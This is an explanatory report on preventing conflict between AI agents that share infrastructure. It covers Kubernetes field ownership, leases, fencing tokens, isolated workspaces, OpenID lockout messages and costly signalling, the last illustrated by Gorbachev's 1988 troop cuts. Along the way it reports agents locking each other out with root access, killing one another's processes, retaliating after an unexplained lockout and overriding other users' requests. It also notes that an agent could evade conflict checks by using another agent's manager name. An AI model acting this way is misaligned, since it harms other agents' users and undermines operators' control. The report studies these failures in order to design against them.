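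The two controllers waste effort but don't escalate, because neither tries to disable the other. The same was true of the Wikipedia bots FrescoBot and Mathbot. An AI agent in the autoscaler's place might well conclude that somebody was sabotaging the service. The migration agents drew a similar conclusion when their programs kept disappearing.

Alibaba Cloud's *Prevent Argo CD from overwriting HPA replica counts* gives the usual remedy for Argo CD, a popular deployment tool. The user deletes the number from the file. Argo CD enforces only the settings in the file, so only the autoscaler then changes the number. Kubernetes also divides running programs among controllers, using labels on each program so that a controller manages only its own. The mathematics agents had no such labels, so their scripts killed anything that looked like a duplicate.

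### Refusing a change to somebody else's setting

Dividing up the settings requires a person to notice the clash first, but a feature called Server-Side Apply can catch the clash when it happens. All changes to Kubernetes settings pass through a central program, the API server. Each setting, such as the number of copies, is called a field. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains that the server records a manager for every field, which is the person or program that last set the value and relies on it. The record includes the manager's name, the type of operation and the time.

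A party that uses Server-Side Apply sends its name and only the fields it is setting. If another manager holds one of those fields at a different value, the API server rejects the request with a conflict error. The requester can then do one of three things.

| Choice | Next request | Value of the field | Manager afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | Leaves the field out | Unchanged | The first party |
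| **Share** | Contains the current value | Unchanged | Both parties |
| **Force** | Repeats the change with a "force" option | Changed | The second party |

If they share the field, either of them will get a conflict error on trying to change it.

In the documentation's example, a developer has applied a file that specifies 3 copies of a service, and so manages that field. The developer then turns on an autoscaler and wants it to control the number. Deleting the number from the file straight away would leave the field without a manager, and the API server would reset it to the default of 1. A service that needed 3 copies would then run on 1 until the autoscaler reacted.

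The simplest solution is to leave the number in the file and wait. When demand rises, the autoscaler writes a new number, say 6, and becomes the manager. The next time the developer applies the file, the API server rejects the change from 6 back to 3. The developer then knows that the autoscaler has taken over and can safely delete the number from the file, and the service keeps its six copies.

A developer who doesn't want to wait can apply a second file, which contains only the number 3, under a made-up manager name such as "handover-to-hpa". Both managers now share the field, so the developer can delete the number from the main file and Kubernetes won't reset it. When the autoscaler first changes the number, Kubernetes removes the temporary manager from the record.

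This protection has large gaps. The API server rejects conflicting changes only if they are made with the apply operation. It never rejects an ordinary update because of a conflict, and the update transfers ownership of the field to whoever made it. The autoscaler in the example took over the field this way, and the developer got no warning. The sender also chooses its own manager name, so an agent that used another agent's name would presumably meet no conflict. Server-Side Apply therefore prevents accidents between honest parties but does not stop an attacker, which Kubernetes leaves to separate access rules.

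Forcing is also common. The documentation strongly recommends that controllers always force changes to objects they own and manage, because a simple program may not be able to do anything useful with a conflict error. If two controllers followed this advice for the same field, they would again overwrite each other endlessly. The controller in Strimzi (2026), a project that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, first tries a change without force. If there is a conflict, the controller logs it, forces the change and logs that too.

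A language-model agent can do better than either, since it can read the error, identify the other manager and ask about the conflict. But with some tools, an agent that has a good reason to change one field might also take several others from their managers. In a post for Kubernetes (2022), a developer complained that the standard command-line tool could force every disputed field or none, even though the API server lets a program choose field by field.

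### What a forced change reveals

Like Wilson's stern guns, managing a field is useful for defense but not for attack. It protects one value and gives the manager no power over anyone else's account, processes or files. For example, an agent that manages the number of copies cannot use that role to lock out the deployment tool.

Losing a dispute over a field also does a party little harm, so it needs less confidence that the other party will hold back in order to hold back itself. By the earlier formula, an agent needs to be more than 50 percent confident if a lockout would leave it with a payoff of 0, but only about 17 percent confident if losing one setting would leave it with 0.8.

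The conflict error also makes hostile changes easier to distinguish from innocent ones. Without it, an agent could overwrite a setting without knowing that anyone else relies on the value. Because the agent receives the error before its change takes effect, it knows about the conflict if it then forces the change, so the override is deliberate.

Suppose that 90 percent of hostile parties and 30 percent of harmless ones would overwrite a given setting within a month. An overwrite then triples the odds of hostility, so an agent that had put the chance of hostility at 5 percent would raise it to 14 percent, as in the earlier lockout example. Now suppose that the server refuses conflicting changes, and that 90 percent of hostile parties but only 3 percent of harmless ones would force them through. A forced change multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the estimate from 5 to 61 percent. But if 60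 percent of harmless parties force changes out of habit, a forced change multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the estimate to 7 percent. The advice to force every time makes sense for simple controllers, but among AI agents it would remove most of this information.

### Claims that expire

A manager that crashes still holds its fields. Kubernetes avoids this problem for some other claims with leases, which expire unless renewed. As Kubernetes' *Leases* explains, a lease records its holder, its duration and when the holder last renewed it. Machines renew leases to show that they are still working. Leases also determine which of several identical controllers is active while the others stand by.

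Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024) sets such a lease to 15 seconds by default. The active controller tries to renew it about every 2 seconds and gives up after 10 seconds without success. A standby controller takes over only after 15 seconds without a renewal, which should give the old one time to stop.

However, the old controller may not detect that its lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016) describes how this goes wrong. A program obtains a lease on a file and then freezes, perhaps while its programming language clears unused memory. The lease expires, and a second program obtains it and writes to the file. The first program then resumes and overwrites the second one's work without detecting that its lease has expired. It could check the time just before writing, but it might freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay a write that the program sent in time. In one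 incident at GitHub, messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

The remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time a program obtains the lease. Each program attaches its token to everything it writes. In Kleppmann's example, the first program gets token 33 and the second gets 34. By the time the first program resumes and sends a write with token 33, the storage system has already accepted a write with token 34, so it rejects the older one. This works only if the storage system itself checks the tokens. Kubernetes' leader-election library has no such check, and its documentation states that it does not guarantee a single active leader. The developers of etcd, the database in which Kubernetes usually keeps its settings, provide a small program that reproduces both the failure and the fix.

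AI agents need fencing more than most programs do, because they pause for longer. The defending agents in Dreadnode's contest sometimes reasoned for two or three minutes, at least eight times as long as a 15-second lease. A background script could keep renewing the lease while an agent reasoned, but the renewals would show only that the script was running. A ten-minute lease would cover the pause, but an agent that crashed would block the others for up to ten minutes.

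Leases remove one cause of suspicion. An agent that fails to renew in time loses its claim under a rule it could have read beforehand, so the loss gives it no new evidence that anyone is hostile. The fencing check then rejects a command without disabling the agent's account, so the agent can still log in and request a new lease. However, a lease cannot make an agent share, because an agent that always renews on time can keep others waiting forever. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) lists this problem, known as lock starvation, among the failures that a log of coding agents' claims can reveal.

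### Task claims in a team that built a compiler

Early in 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic used a much simpler kind of claim. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. They wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000, and the result could compile the Linux operating system. No agent was in charge, and Carlini set up no means of communication besides the claims and the shared code.

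Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in its own container, an isolated environment with separate files and processes. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git, which tracked the code, rejected the second file, and the second agent had to choose another task. An agent deleted the task's file after merging its work into the shared version of the code.

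These claims resemble Kubernetes' field managers because the system refuses the second claim but does nothing to the agent that made it. They protected less, however, because a claim covered only the name of a task, and two agents with different tasks could still edit the same lines. Merge conflicts, in which Git cannot combine two changes automatically, were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. Carlini also mentions no time limit on claims, so if an agent crashed, its claim would probably have stayed until another agent removed it.

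The compiler team's loose claims were good enough because they only had to save effort. Kleppmann distinguishes locks used for this purpose from locks that keep data correct. If an effort-saving lock fails, two programs do the same work, but the failure of a lock that protects data can corrupt a file or cause the wrong dose of a drug. Sarkar found that a shared record of claims cut the share of coding agents' work that repeated a teammate's task from 78 percent to zero and more than tripled their useful output.

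Claims stopped helping once the compiler team had only one task left. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. The agents then found different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again.

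Carlini also saw an agent accidentally end its own session by running a command that kills every running copy of the bash shell. An agent in its own container harms only itself this way. If several agents shared a machine and an account, the same command could kill all their sessions, and any agent that survived would have good reason to suspect an attack.

### Fewer rights and separate workspaces

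These examples support a more general argument that most conflicts between agents disappear if each agent has its own workspace and only the rights its task requires. Security specialists call this limit on rights least privilege. *The Agents Called a Truce* blames the lockouts in the migration test on the decision to give the agents root access, and argues that a worker agent should never have it.

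Least privilege also weakens Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, because an agent doesn't make itself safer by striking first at one that has no administrator rights. Separate workspaces help at an earlier stage by preventing the accidental overwriting that made the migration agents suspicious of each other.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared two ways of keeping agents from interfering with each other. Some teams shared one workspace and were told not to interfere. In other teams, each agent had its own worktree, a separate working copy of the code that Git can later merge. The table shows the scores, in percent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

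| Task | One agent | Team in a shared workspace | Team in separate workspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reproducing research papers** | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| **Writing Python libraries** | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

On the research papers, the team in a shared workspace did slightly worse than a single agent. The teams in separate workspaces did best on both tasks, though they cost about twice as much as one agent on the first and four times as much on the second. The agents had no conflicting goals, so the scores measure accidental interference, not hostility.

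Developers have come to similar conclusions from experience. In the study behind *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once divided the work so the agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One developer had let the work overlap, and spent more time reconciling the differences than it would have taken to do the tasks in sequence.

Agents' workspaces are often less separate than they appear. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can confine an agent to a worktree and block its attempts to edit the main copy. But according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the worktrees still share Git's directory. If a user lets the tool run a certain command without asking in one worktree, that permission usually applies in all the others.

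Isolation also postpones some clashes until the agents combine their work. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed 716 pairs of code changes that agents had proposed at overlapping times. The text of the two changes clashed in 41.7 percent of pairs from different agents and 19.8 percent of pairs from the same agent. The gap was smaller within the same projects, so it is weak evidence that mixing different agents causes more clashes. Clashes at this stage are fairly harmless because Git reports them before either change damages the other.

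### What ownership and isolation leave unsettled

Someone or something still has to hold administrator rights, at least to create accounts and remove crashed agents' claims. If an AI agent holds these rights, the other agents depend on its judgment and cannot undo its mistakes. A safer administrator would be a person or a simple program outside the agents' control, like the gateway that connected the 1,000 agents in Martin's run to their shared code.

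The protection works only if agents can't bypass the checkpoint. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) applies leases and fencing tokens to coding agents, which must declare their intended changes before making them. Its guarantees cover only changes made through its own broker, and an agent with root access could write to the files directly.

In Nikolaev's small test, strict claims also kept agents from working in parallel. When two agents worked freely in parallel, both features worked in 2 of 6 pairs of tasks. With strict claims, both features worked in all 6 pairs, but only because the system made one agent wait for the other every time. A looser version let half of the pairs start in parallel and succeeded in 3. Nikolaev acknowledges that six pairs are too few to rank the methods. Running every pair in sequence succeeded in 4, so some of the differences may be chance.

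Ownership also does not determine whose goal is right. If the backend in the migration test had been a field in Kubernetes, the first agent to deploy would have become its manager, and the other two would have received conflict errors. That would have been much better than a deployment war, but the fastest agent would have set the language even if its user had the weakest reason for choosing it. A conflict error is useful here mainly because it gives an agent a chance to stop and ask a person. An agent with firm instructions to finish could use the force option instead.

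Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that served different users and shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four of their simulated settings, the group did worse than when one agent served everybody, and some agents overrode other users' requests. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. A record of who manages each setting provides neither a leader nor priorities.

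Finally, isolation can reduce joint work. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, unlike the older models, but largely by avoiding files that others had written. Only Sonnet 5 agents had both a high acceptance rate and a good deal of shared code. Anthropic accepts a similar trade-off in its chat product, where Claude runs code in a temporary container. The container minimizes possible damage but also prevents Claude from reaching the user's files or keeping a workspace between sessions.

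An isolated agent may not know that it is missing something. In *Fleet Interference*, the programmer kody-w describes giving four parallel workers a worktree each. The file that listed one worker's assignments never reached its copy, so that worker reported that it had nothing to do. Anthropic had a related problem, according to Martin. Its early attempts to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that showed all of them which parts of the proof were still open.

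## Standard messages that say why access was withdrawn

A conflict error in Kubernetes identifies the other manager, so an agent that receives one knows whom to ask. A failed login doesn't tell the agent who withdrew its access. Microsoft Defender records why it disabled an account, but only the security team sees the record. Companies have a standard way to send such reasons between services, and with small changes it could also be used to send them to the agent that lost access.

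The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, publishes the two specifications for these messages. The Shared Signals Framework sets out how services exchange messages about security events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines particular events, such as the end of a session. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* describes these two and a third specification, for account changes, as the first global standards of their kind.

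### How one service notifies another

Employees and agents often log in once, through an identity provider (a service that checks who they are), and then use many applications. Each application keeps its own session open, so if the identity provider withdraws access at noon, an application that doesn't check with it again may leave the session open until the evening.

Under the framework, the identity provider (the transmitter) sends the application (the receiver) a message when it revokes the session. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) lets the transmitter push each message to an address the receiver has chosen, or lets the receiver collect waiting messages. The subject of a message can be "human or robotic", so the framework covers an AI agent's session.

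A receiver that gets no messages for a week cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the connection has failed. It can therefore send the transmitter a string of its choosing, which the transmitter must return in a test message. A transmitter must also tell the receiver before pausing the connection.

The messages use the format defined in *Security Event Token (SET)* (Hunt, Jones and colleagues, 2018), a standard from the internet's main technical standards body. Each message states a fact from the issuer's point of view, and receivers cannot assume it is a command. An application that learns of a revoked session may end its own session, watch the account more closely or do nothing, unless it and the issuer have agreed that it must act.

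### One message, field by field

The table goes through an example from *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) in which an identity provider reports that it has revoked a session.

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **iss** | The identity provider's address | Identifies the issuer |
| **jti** | A long code | Identifies this message, so that a receiver can recognize a duplicate |
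| **iat** | 1615305159 | Time of issue in seconds since 1970 (March 9, 2021, 15:52:39 UTC) |
| **aud** | The application's address | Identifies the intended receiver |
| **txn** | 8675309 | Identifies the underlying event |
| **sub_id** | Codes for a session, a user and a customer organization | Identifies whose session ended |
| **events** | session-revoked | Gives the type of event and contains the four fields below |
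| **initiating_entity** | policy | Gives the kind of initiator, here an automatic rule |
| **reason_admin** | "Landspeed Policy Violation: C076E82F" | Reason for logs and audits |
| **reason_user** | "Access attempt from multiple regions." | Reason to display to the user, also given in Spanish |
| **event_timestamp** | 1615304991 | Time the session ended, 168 seconds before the message |

A landspeed rule flags logins from places too far apart for anyone to have traveled between them in the time between logins. This makes sense for people, but an AI agent may run on servers in Virginia and Frankfurt within the same minute. The agent could break the rule even if nobody had stolen its password, and it could work out what had gone wrong from the displayed reason alone.

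The txn field helps prevent an error discussed earlier, in which an agent counts one incident as several lockouts. If an identity provider revokes an agent's session and then its key for the same reason, the messages reporting the two revocations can have the same txn value. The agent should then raise its estimate of hostility only once.

The initiator field has four possible values: admin, user, policy and system. These give the type of initiator but not its identity, so "admin" could mean a member of staff, an AI agent with administrator rights, or an intruder who has stolen those rights.

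The last four fields in the table are optional, so a service can send a valid message reporting a revocation without giving a reason. CAEP also has no field for how long a lockout will last or where to appeal. Services may add their own fields, but receivers must ignore any they don't understand, so both sides would have to agree on the additions first.

Messages can also arrive late. Hunt and colleagues describe a user who has to log out and back in, only for a delayed notice about the old session to end the new one. An agent in that position would be locked out a second time without anyone intending it. The example in the table avoids this problem by identifying the exact session, since a new session would have a different code.

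### What a signature proves

Hunt and colleagues require a trusted issuer to sign each message unless the services protect it from tampering in some other way. With a public-key signature, the transmitter computes the signature from the message and a private key that only it holds. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, which it finds through the transmitter's published configuration. The check fails if anyone has changed "policy" to "admin" in transit. The receiver must also confirm that the issuer in the message is the one it set up the connection with. A separate profile from the OpenID Foundation (2026) requires encrypted connections between the two services.

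The framework's sample message header specifies another method, HS256, in which both sides hold the same secret key. This keeps outsiders from forging messages, but the signature can't settle a dispute between the two sides over who wrote a message, because either could have produced it. A public-key signature is better for agents that may later have to show a message to a person.

If the key is still secret, a valid signature therefore shows who sent the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the stated reason is true. CyberBot II, the Wikipedia bot whose bug made it delete references, described its edits as rescuing sources, and signing those summaries would not have made them accurate. A signed reason can also be a deliberate lie. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account at the identity provider can revoke a session there, and the provider may then send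 a correctly signed message with whatever reason the intruder typed.

The private key must also be stored where the agents cannot reach it. In Anthropic's migration test, every agent had root on the shared server, so any of them could have copied a key stored there and signed messages with it. An agent with root can also disable a Unix account directly, and an outside identity provider may then have no event to report. The messages are most useful where every revocation must go through a service that the agents do not control.

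### What the locked-out agent could do next

In the example from the beginning, one agent looks after a customer database and another copies it every night for a sales report. Suppose the first agent asks the identity provider to end the second agent's session, and the second agent receives the reason "Unusually large downloads. Contact the database team, case 4471." In the original example, the second agent retaliated because it had no explanation. This message gives it evidence that the lockout was deliberate, covers one session, and rests on a suspicion the agent can answer. It can stop work and ask its operator to explain the nightly copy to the database team.

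Different messages call for different responses.

| Message | Likely situation | Next step in place of retrying |
|---|---|---|
| **Session revoked by policy, several regions** | A rule misread the agent's own servers, or someone stole its password | Appeal with a list of server locations, and ask the operator to check for theft |
| **Session revoked by an administrator, large downloads** | Somebody suspects data theft | Pause the job and ask the operator to contact the database team |
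| **Credential changed, type "update"** | Somebody replaced a key, perhaps on schedule | Fetch the new key through the usual channel |
| **Account disabled, reason "hijacking"** | The provider believes a thief is using the account | Stop completely and call a person |
| **Session revoked, no reason** | The lockout was deliberate, but the cause is unknown | Wait, and ask the operator |

These distinctions make it possible to tell apart several causes of a lockout that look the same from a failed login. The framework also supports a message that an account is active again. An agent that doesn't know when a lockout will end has to keep testing its login, which looks like an intrusion. The agent's operator could instead have software wait for the message and then restart the agent.

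However, CAEP messages go from service to service, so the agent learns the reason only if someone passes it on. The receiving application has to display the version of the reason meant for users, but an agent that has lost its session may not be able to open the application. The company would then have to include the reason with the failed login or send it to the agent's operator. CAEP also defines no event for an appeal, so a contact address that still works during a lockout would be valuable.

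### When a free message is worth believing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no effort or resources to send, commits the sender to nothing and cannot be checked. A stated reason for a lockout is often close to cheap talk. Such a message can still be useful, depending on what the sender gains if the receiver believes it.

Suppose two agents notice that a database needs a restart. If both restart it, they interrupt each other, and if neither does, the database stays slow. One writes, "I will restart it at 14:00." The other has good reason to believe this, because lying would cause the problem the sender wants to avoid. The message works without a signature, a penalty or any trust in the sender's character.

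A promise not to lock the other agent out is harder to believe. In the basic game, one agent gets more if the other holds back, whether the first plans to hold back or to strike, so it would make the promise either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990 about games like the Stag Hunt.

The promise may still help, because an agent that expects to be believed does better by keeping its word (4) than by breaking it (3). Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the other party is hostile, and that a harmless party, worried about being struck first, would hold back only half the time. The chance that the other party holds back is then 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48 percent, just below the threshold of one half, so the agent strikes. If exchanging promises reassures harmless parties enough that they hold back 90 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 86 percent and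 the agent holds back too. The promises reduce the fear between harmless parties but don't change the 5 percent, since a hostile party would make the same promise.

Much the same applies to reasons for a lockout. Suppose that after one lockout, an agent estimates a 14 percent chance that the other party is hostile. If 90 percent of harmless parties and 60 percent of hostile ones would send a plausible reason, receiving one lowers the estimate only to about 10 percent. Once such messages are common, their absence is stronger evidence than their presence. Here, 10 percent of harmless parties and 40 percent of hostile ones send nothing, so silence raises the estimate from 14 to 39 percent. An agent should raise its estimate this way only for a service that it knows sends reasons. Otherwise, it will wrongly suspect harmless companies that have not adopted the standard.

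A reason is worth more when the agent can test part of it. A notice of a key replacement predicts that a new key is waiting in the usual place, and the agent can look. (A costly signal is stronger evidence still.)

### How well agents judge what others tell them

Agents also have to recognize false messages. In one of the tests Anthropic published in August 2026, a "listener" agent made ten to fifteen decisions about conditions it could not observe, such as which of several routes was faster. Its only information came from four scouts, scripted programs that each reported on part of the situation, with some overlap. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. The researchers never told the listener that a source might be unreliable, so it had to notice that one scout kept contradicting the others.

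Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple strategies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Newer models generally performed closer to a listener that knew who was lying, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

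A locked-out agent usually has a harder task than these listeners, because it has only one message and nothing to compare it with. The experiment suggests giving agents several independent sources, such as a status page, the operator and a colleague with a separate account. A stronger model could make good use of them. Agents that all repeat the same notice would not count as independent sources.

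A second Anthropic test shows that more suspicion is not a general solution. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The weaker groups did worse than chance because they followed the evidence that all their members had.

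Agents on a shared server could easily fail in this way. Three agents whose logins fail together may agree that they are under attack, while a fourth knows that an administrator had planned to replace the keys that night. The fourth has to speak up, and the others have to believe it even though they all agree with each other. A model trained to distrust every unconfirmed claim would handle the lying scout better, but it would be more likely to dismiss the fourth agent's correct explanation.

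Models may also misjudge claims of permission. In the college competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, saying that security work was authorized made models more likely to refuse it. An agent with the same tendency might treat "an administrator approved this lockout" as a warning sign even when it is true. Giving the agent a way to confirm the approval would help more than making the message more persuasive.

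### Identities that last beyond one exchange

Anthropic observes that people trust each other conditionally, with help from reputations and courts, while agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and "no court to appeal to". A reputation requires a lasting identity. A party that will use the same name next month has something to lose by lying today.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier and making information about the instance available to whoever deals with it, partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. The Wikipedia editors who tried to stop TomWikiAssist had this problem. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues extended the idea to shared systems outside the agents, including ways to link an agent to a responsible person, report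 incidents and undo harmful actions. An incident channel would give a locked-out agent a place to appeal, which it now lacks, and a way to undo actions would reduce the harm from a mistaken lockout.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a directory in which agents can find each other by name and capability, and a common layer that would revoke an agent's access consistently across different systems. It also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that don't reveal the information behind it. An agent might prove that it is allowed to read a database without disclosing its instructions. Such proofs would address the suspicion that caused many lockouts in this report's examples, but they would not settle a conflict like the one over three programming languages, where every agent had permission.

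The US government's work has so far produced no common standard for agent identities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

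The most relevant work is a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. A temporary identity limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, but it lets an agent escape a bad record. Attaching the record to the operator and giving the agent short-lived keys would avoid most of this tradeoff.

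Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that the center plans a demonstration project. The center has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In reply to a separate NIST request for information on the security of AI agents, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that identity systems don't provide the detailed control that agents and their users expect. In August, NIST wrote that many of the weaknesses in how organizations identify agents have troubled identity systems for decades. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Companies that want agents to receive reasons for a lockout don't need to wait for NIST, since the OpenID specifications are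 final and already cover robotic users.

### Explaining a lockout to an intruder

Security teams have a good reason to say little, because the locked-out party may be a real intruder. From the message "Access attempt from multiple regions", an intruder can learn to make its next attempt from the victim's own region. An exact time lets it work out which of its actions set off the alarm. Even a notice that says only that the lockout was deliberate reveals that somebody has detected the intruder, which might otherwise have wasted an hour troubleshooting a supposed fault.

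The usual reply is that issuers can give different recipients different detail. Hunt and colleagues advise issuers to fit each message to what its recipient needs, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues tell transmitters to check that they may share the information with the receiver. CAEP's two reason fields follow the same principle. But both fields are in the same message, so an agent that could read the application's incoming messages would also see the administrator's version. A company worried about intruders should send separate messages.

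The security team could receive the rule and the evidence. The agent's registered operator could receive the general reason, sent to contact details recorded before the lockout, because an intruder would supply its own. The agent might get only a notice that the lockout was deliberate, a case number and an instruction to wait. Hunt and colleagues also suggest giving approximate times and delaying messages to protect privacy. Both measures would make it harder for an intruder to work out which action exposed it.

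An intruder can still learn from that short notice that it has been detected, but the notice also helps the defender tell intruders from harmless agents. In the earlier example, 60 percent of intruders and 20 percent of harmless agents switched credentials after a lockout, so one switch raised the defender's estimate of the probability that an agent was an intruder from 5 to 14 percent. If a clear instruction to wait reduces the share of harmless agents that switch to 4 percent, a switch is 15 times as likely to come from an intruder as from a harmless agent, and the estimate rises to 44 percent. An intruder can avoid raising the estimate this way only by waiting too, which gives the defender more time.

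The notice can do harm while investigators are still looking for an intruder's other accounts, because it may prompt the intruder to hide them or use them at once. Investigators could reasonably withhold the notice for an hour or two. During that time, an innocent agent would know only that its login had failed, so its operator should tell it in advance that a short delay before the explanation is normal.

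## Soviet troop cuts in 1988 and the cost of a convincing signal

A message explaining a lockout takes almost no effort to send, so a hostile party can send one too. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had a similar problem in 1988, when many Western officials doubted he meant what he said about peace. On December 7 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces without waiting for the West to do the same.

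### What Gorbachev gave up

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988), the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops within two years, about a tenth of its total. It would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from its European territory and its allies' countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* put the tank, artillery and aircraft cuts at 18, 27 and 18 percent of the Soviet totals.

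The choice of forces mattered more than the totals. In East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, where Soviet troops stood closest to the West, Gorbachev promised to withdraw only about 10 percent of the troops but 5,000 tanks, more than half of those there according to *Serious Move on Military Gridlock*, another commentary in the same newspaper. Six tank divisions would leave and disband, and assault landing and river-crossing units would leave too. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* noted that these forces looked "particularly offensive to NATO". An army needs them to advance against resistance but has much less use for them in holding its own ground. Gorbachev said that the remaining divisions would lose many of their tanks and become "clearly defensive". In Jervis's terms, he was making defense easier to distinguish from attack.

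### How Western governments reacted

*Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) collects Soviet and American documents that show how little Washington had expected this. In an estimate two weeks before the speech, US intelligence analysts predicted that Moscow would prefer to negotiate cuts on both sides. They also said the Soviets might reorganize their units to fight better and call that a reduction. Doug MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. He said that if his analysts had predicted a week earlier that Moscow would unilaterally cut 500,000 troops, people would have called them crazy.

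After Gorbachev's surprise announcement, Americans still disagreed about Soviet intentions. President-elect George H. W. Bush wanted time to review American policy, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought Gorbachev was creating a mood of optimism that would weaken Western resolve. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* asked whether the 500,000 would be combat troops or construction brigades. It also pointed out that Moscow was already finding it hard to keep such a large army because its pool of recruits was shrinking. This was a good objection, because a cut that a government would soon have to make anyway is weak evidence of its intentions. In April 1989, American intelligence analysts were still divided. Some thought Moscow wanted breathing space and might return to confrontation once its economy recovered, while others saw a lasting change.

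Gorbachev had also kept the size of the Soviet military budget secret. On November 3 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that the country spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did, and that publishing the figures would ruin his new foreign policy. Western governments would probably have taken this secrecy as a bad sign, but he was hiding the figures to protect a real attempt at peace.

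Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that the hopeful analysts were right and that Bush's caution wasted at least a year. This is easier to see now that the Soviet files are open. In early 1989 the speech was still largely a promise, because the tank divisions had until 1991 to leave. Bush and Gorbachev did not meet again until December 1989, after the Berlin Wall had opened. In the autumn of 1991 Bush ordered the withdrawal of many tactical nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev immediately did the same.

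### A concession that only a peaceful party can afford

The American political scientist Andrew Kydd used Gorbachev's policy to illustrate a general theory of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed the theory in the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A concession is convincing when it gives up something that a hostile party would need but a trustworthy one can do without. A Soviet government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed its forward tank divisions and river-crossing units, but one that wanted only to defend itself could have given up many of them. Kydd argues that a series of such concessions, many of them unilateral, eventually convinced even very suspicious observers.

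The same logic applies to two agents on a server. Suppose being trusted is worth 3 to a peaceful agent and 5 to a hostile one, which can gain more from a victim that has lowered its guard. The peaceful agent loses 1 by giving up administrator rights, because some of its work becomes slower. The hostile agent loses 6, because it needed those rights for its attack.

| | Peaceful agent | Hostile agent |
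|---|---|---|
| **Value of being trusted** | 3 | 5 |
| **Cost of giving up administrator rights** | 1 | 6 |
| **Net gain from giving them up** | 2 | −1 |
| **Net gain from a written promise, which costs nothing** | 3 | 5 |

Only the peaceful agent gives up its rights, even though the hostile one wants trust more. Both would make the promise, so it does not distinguish them. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result in a model of relations between groups. If every kind of sender wants to be trusted, free messages reveal nothing about who is hostile, but even a very small difference in what the messages cost can make them partly informative.

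The signal works only while peaceful agents lose less than 3 by sending it and hostile agents lose more than 5. A hostile agent that has secretly created a second administrator account might lose only 1 by giving up the first, so it would send the signal. A peaceful agent that needs administrator rights every night to maintain a database might lose 4 by giving them up, so it would keep them.

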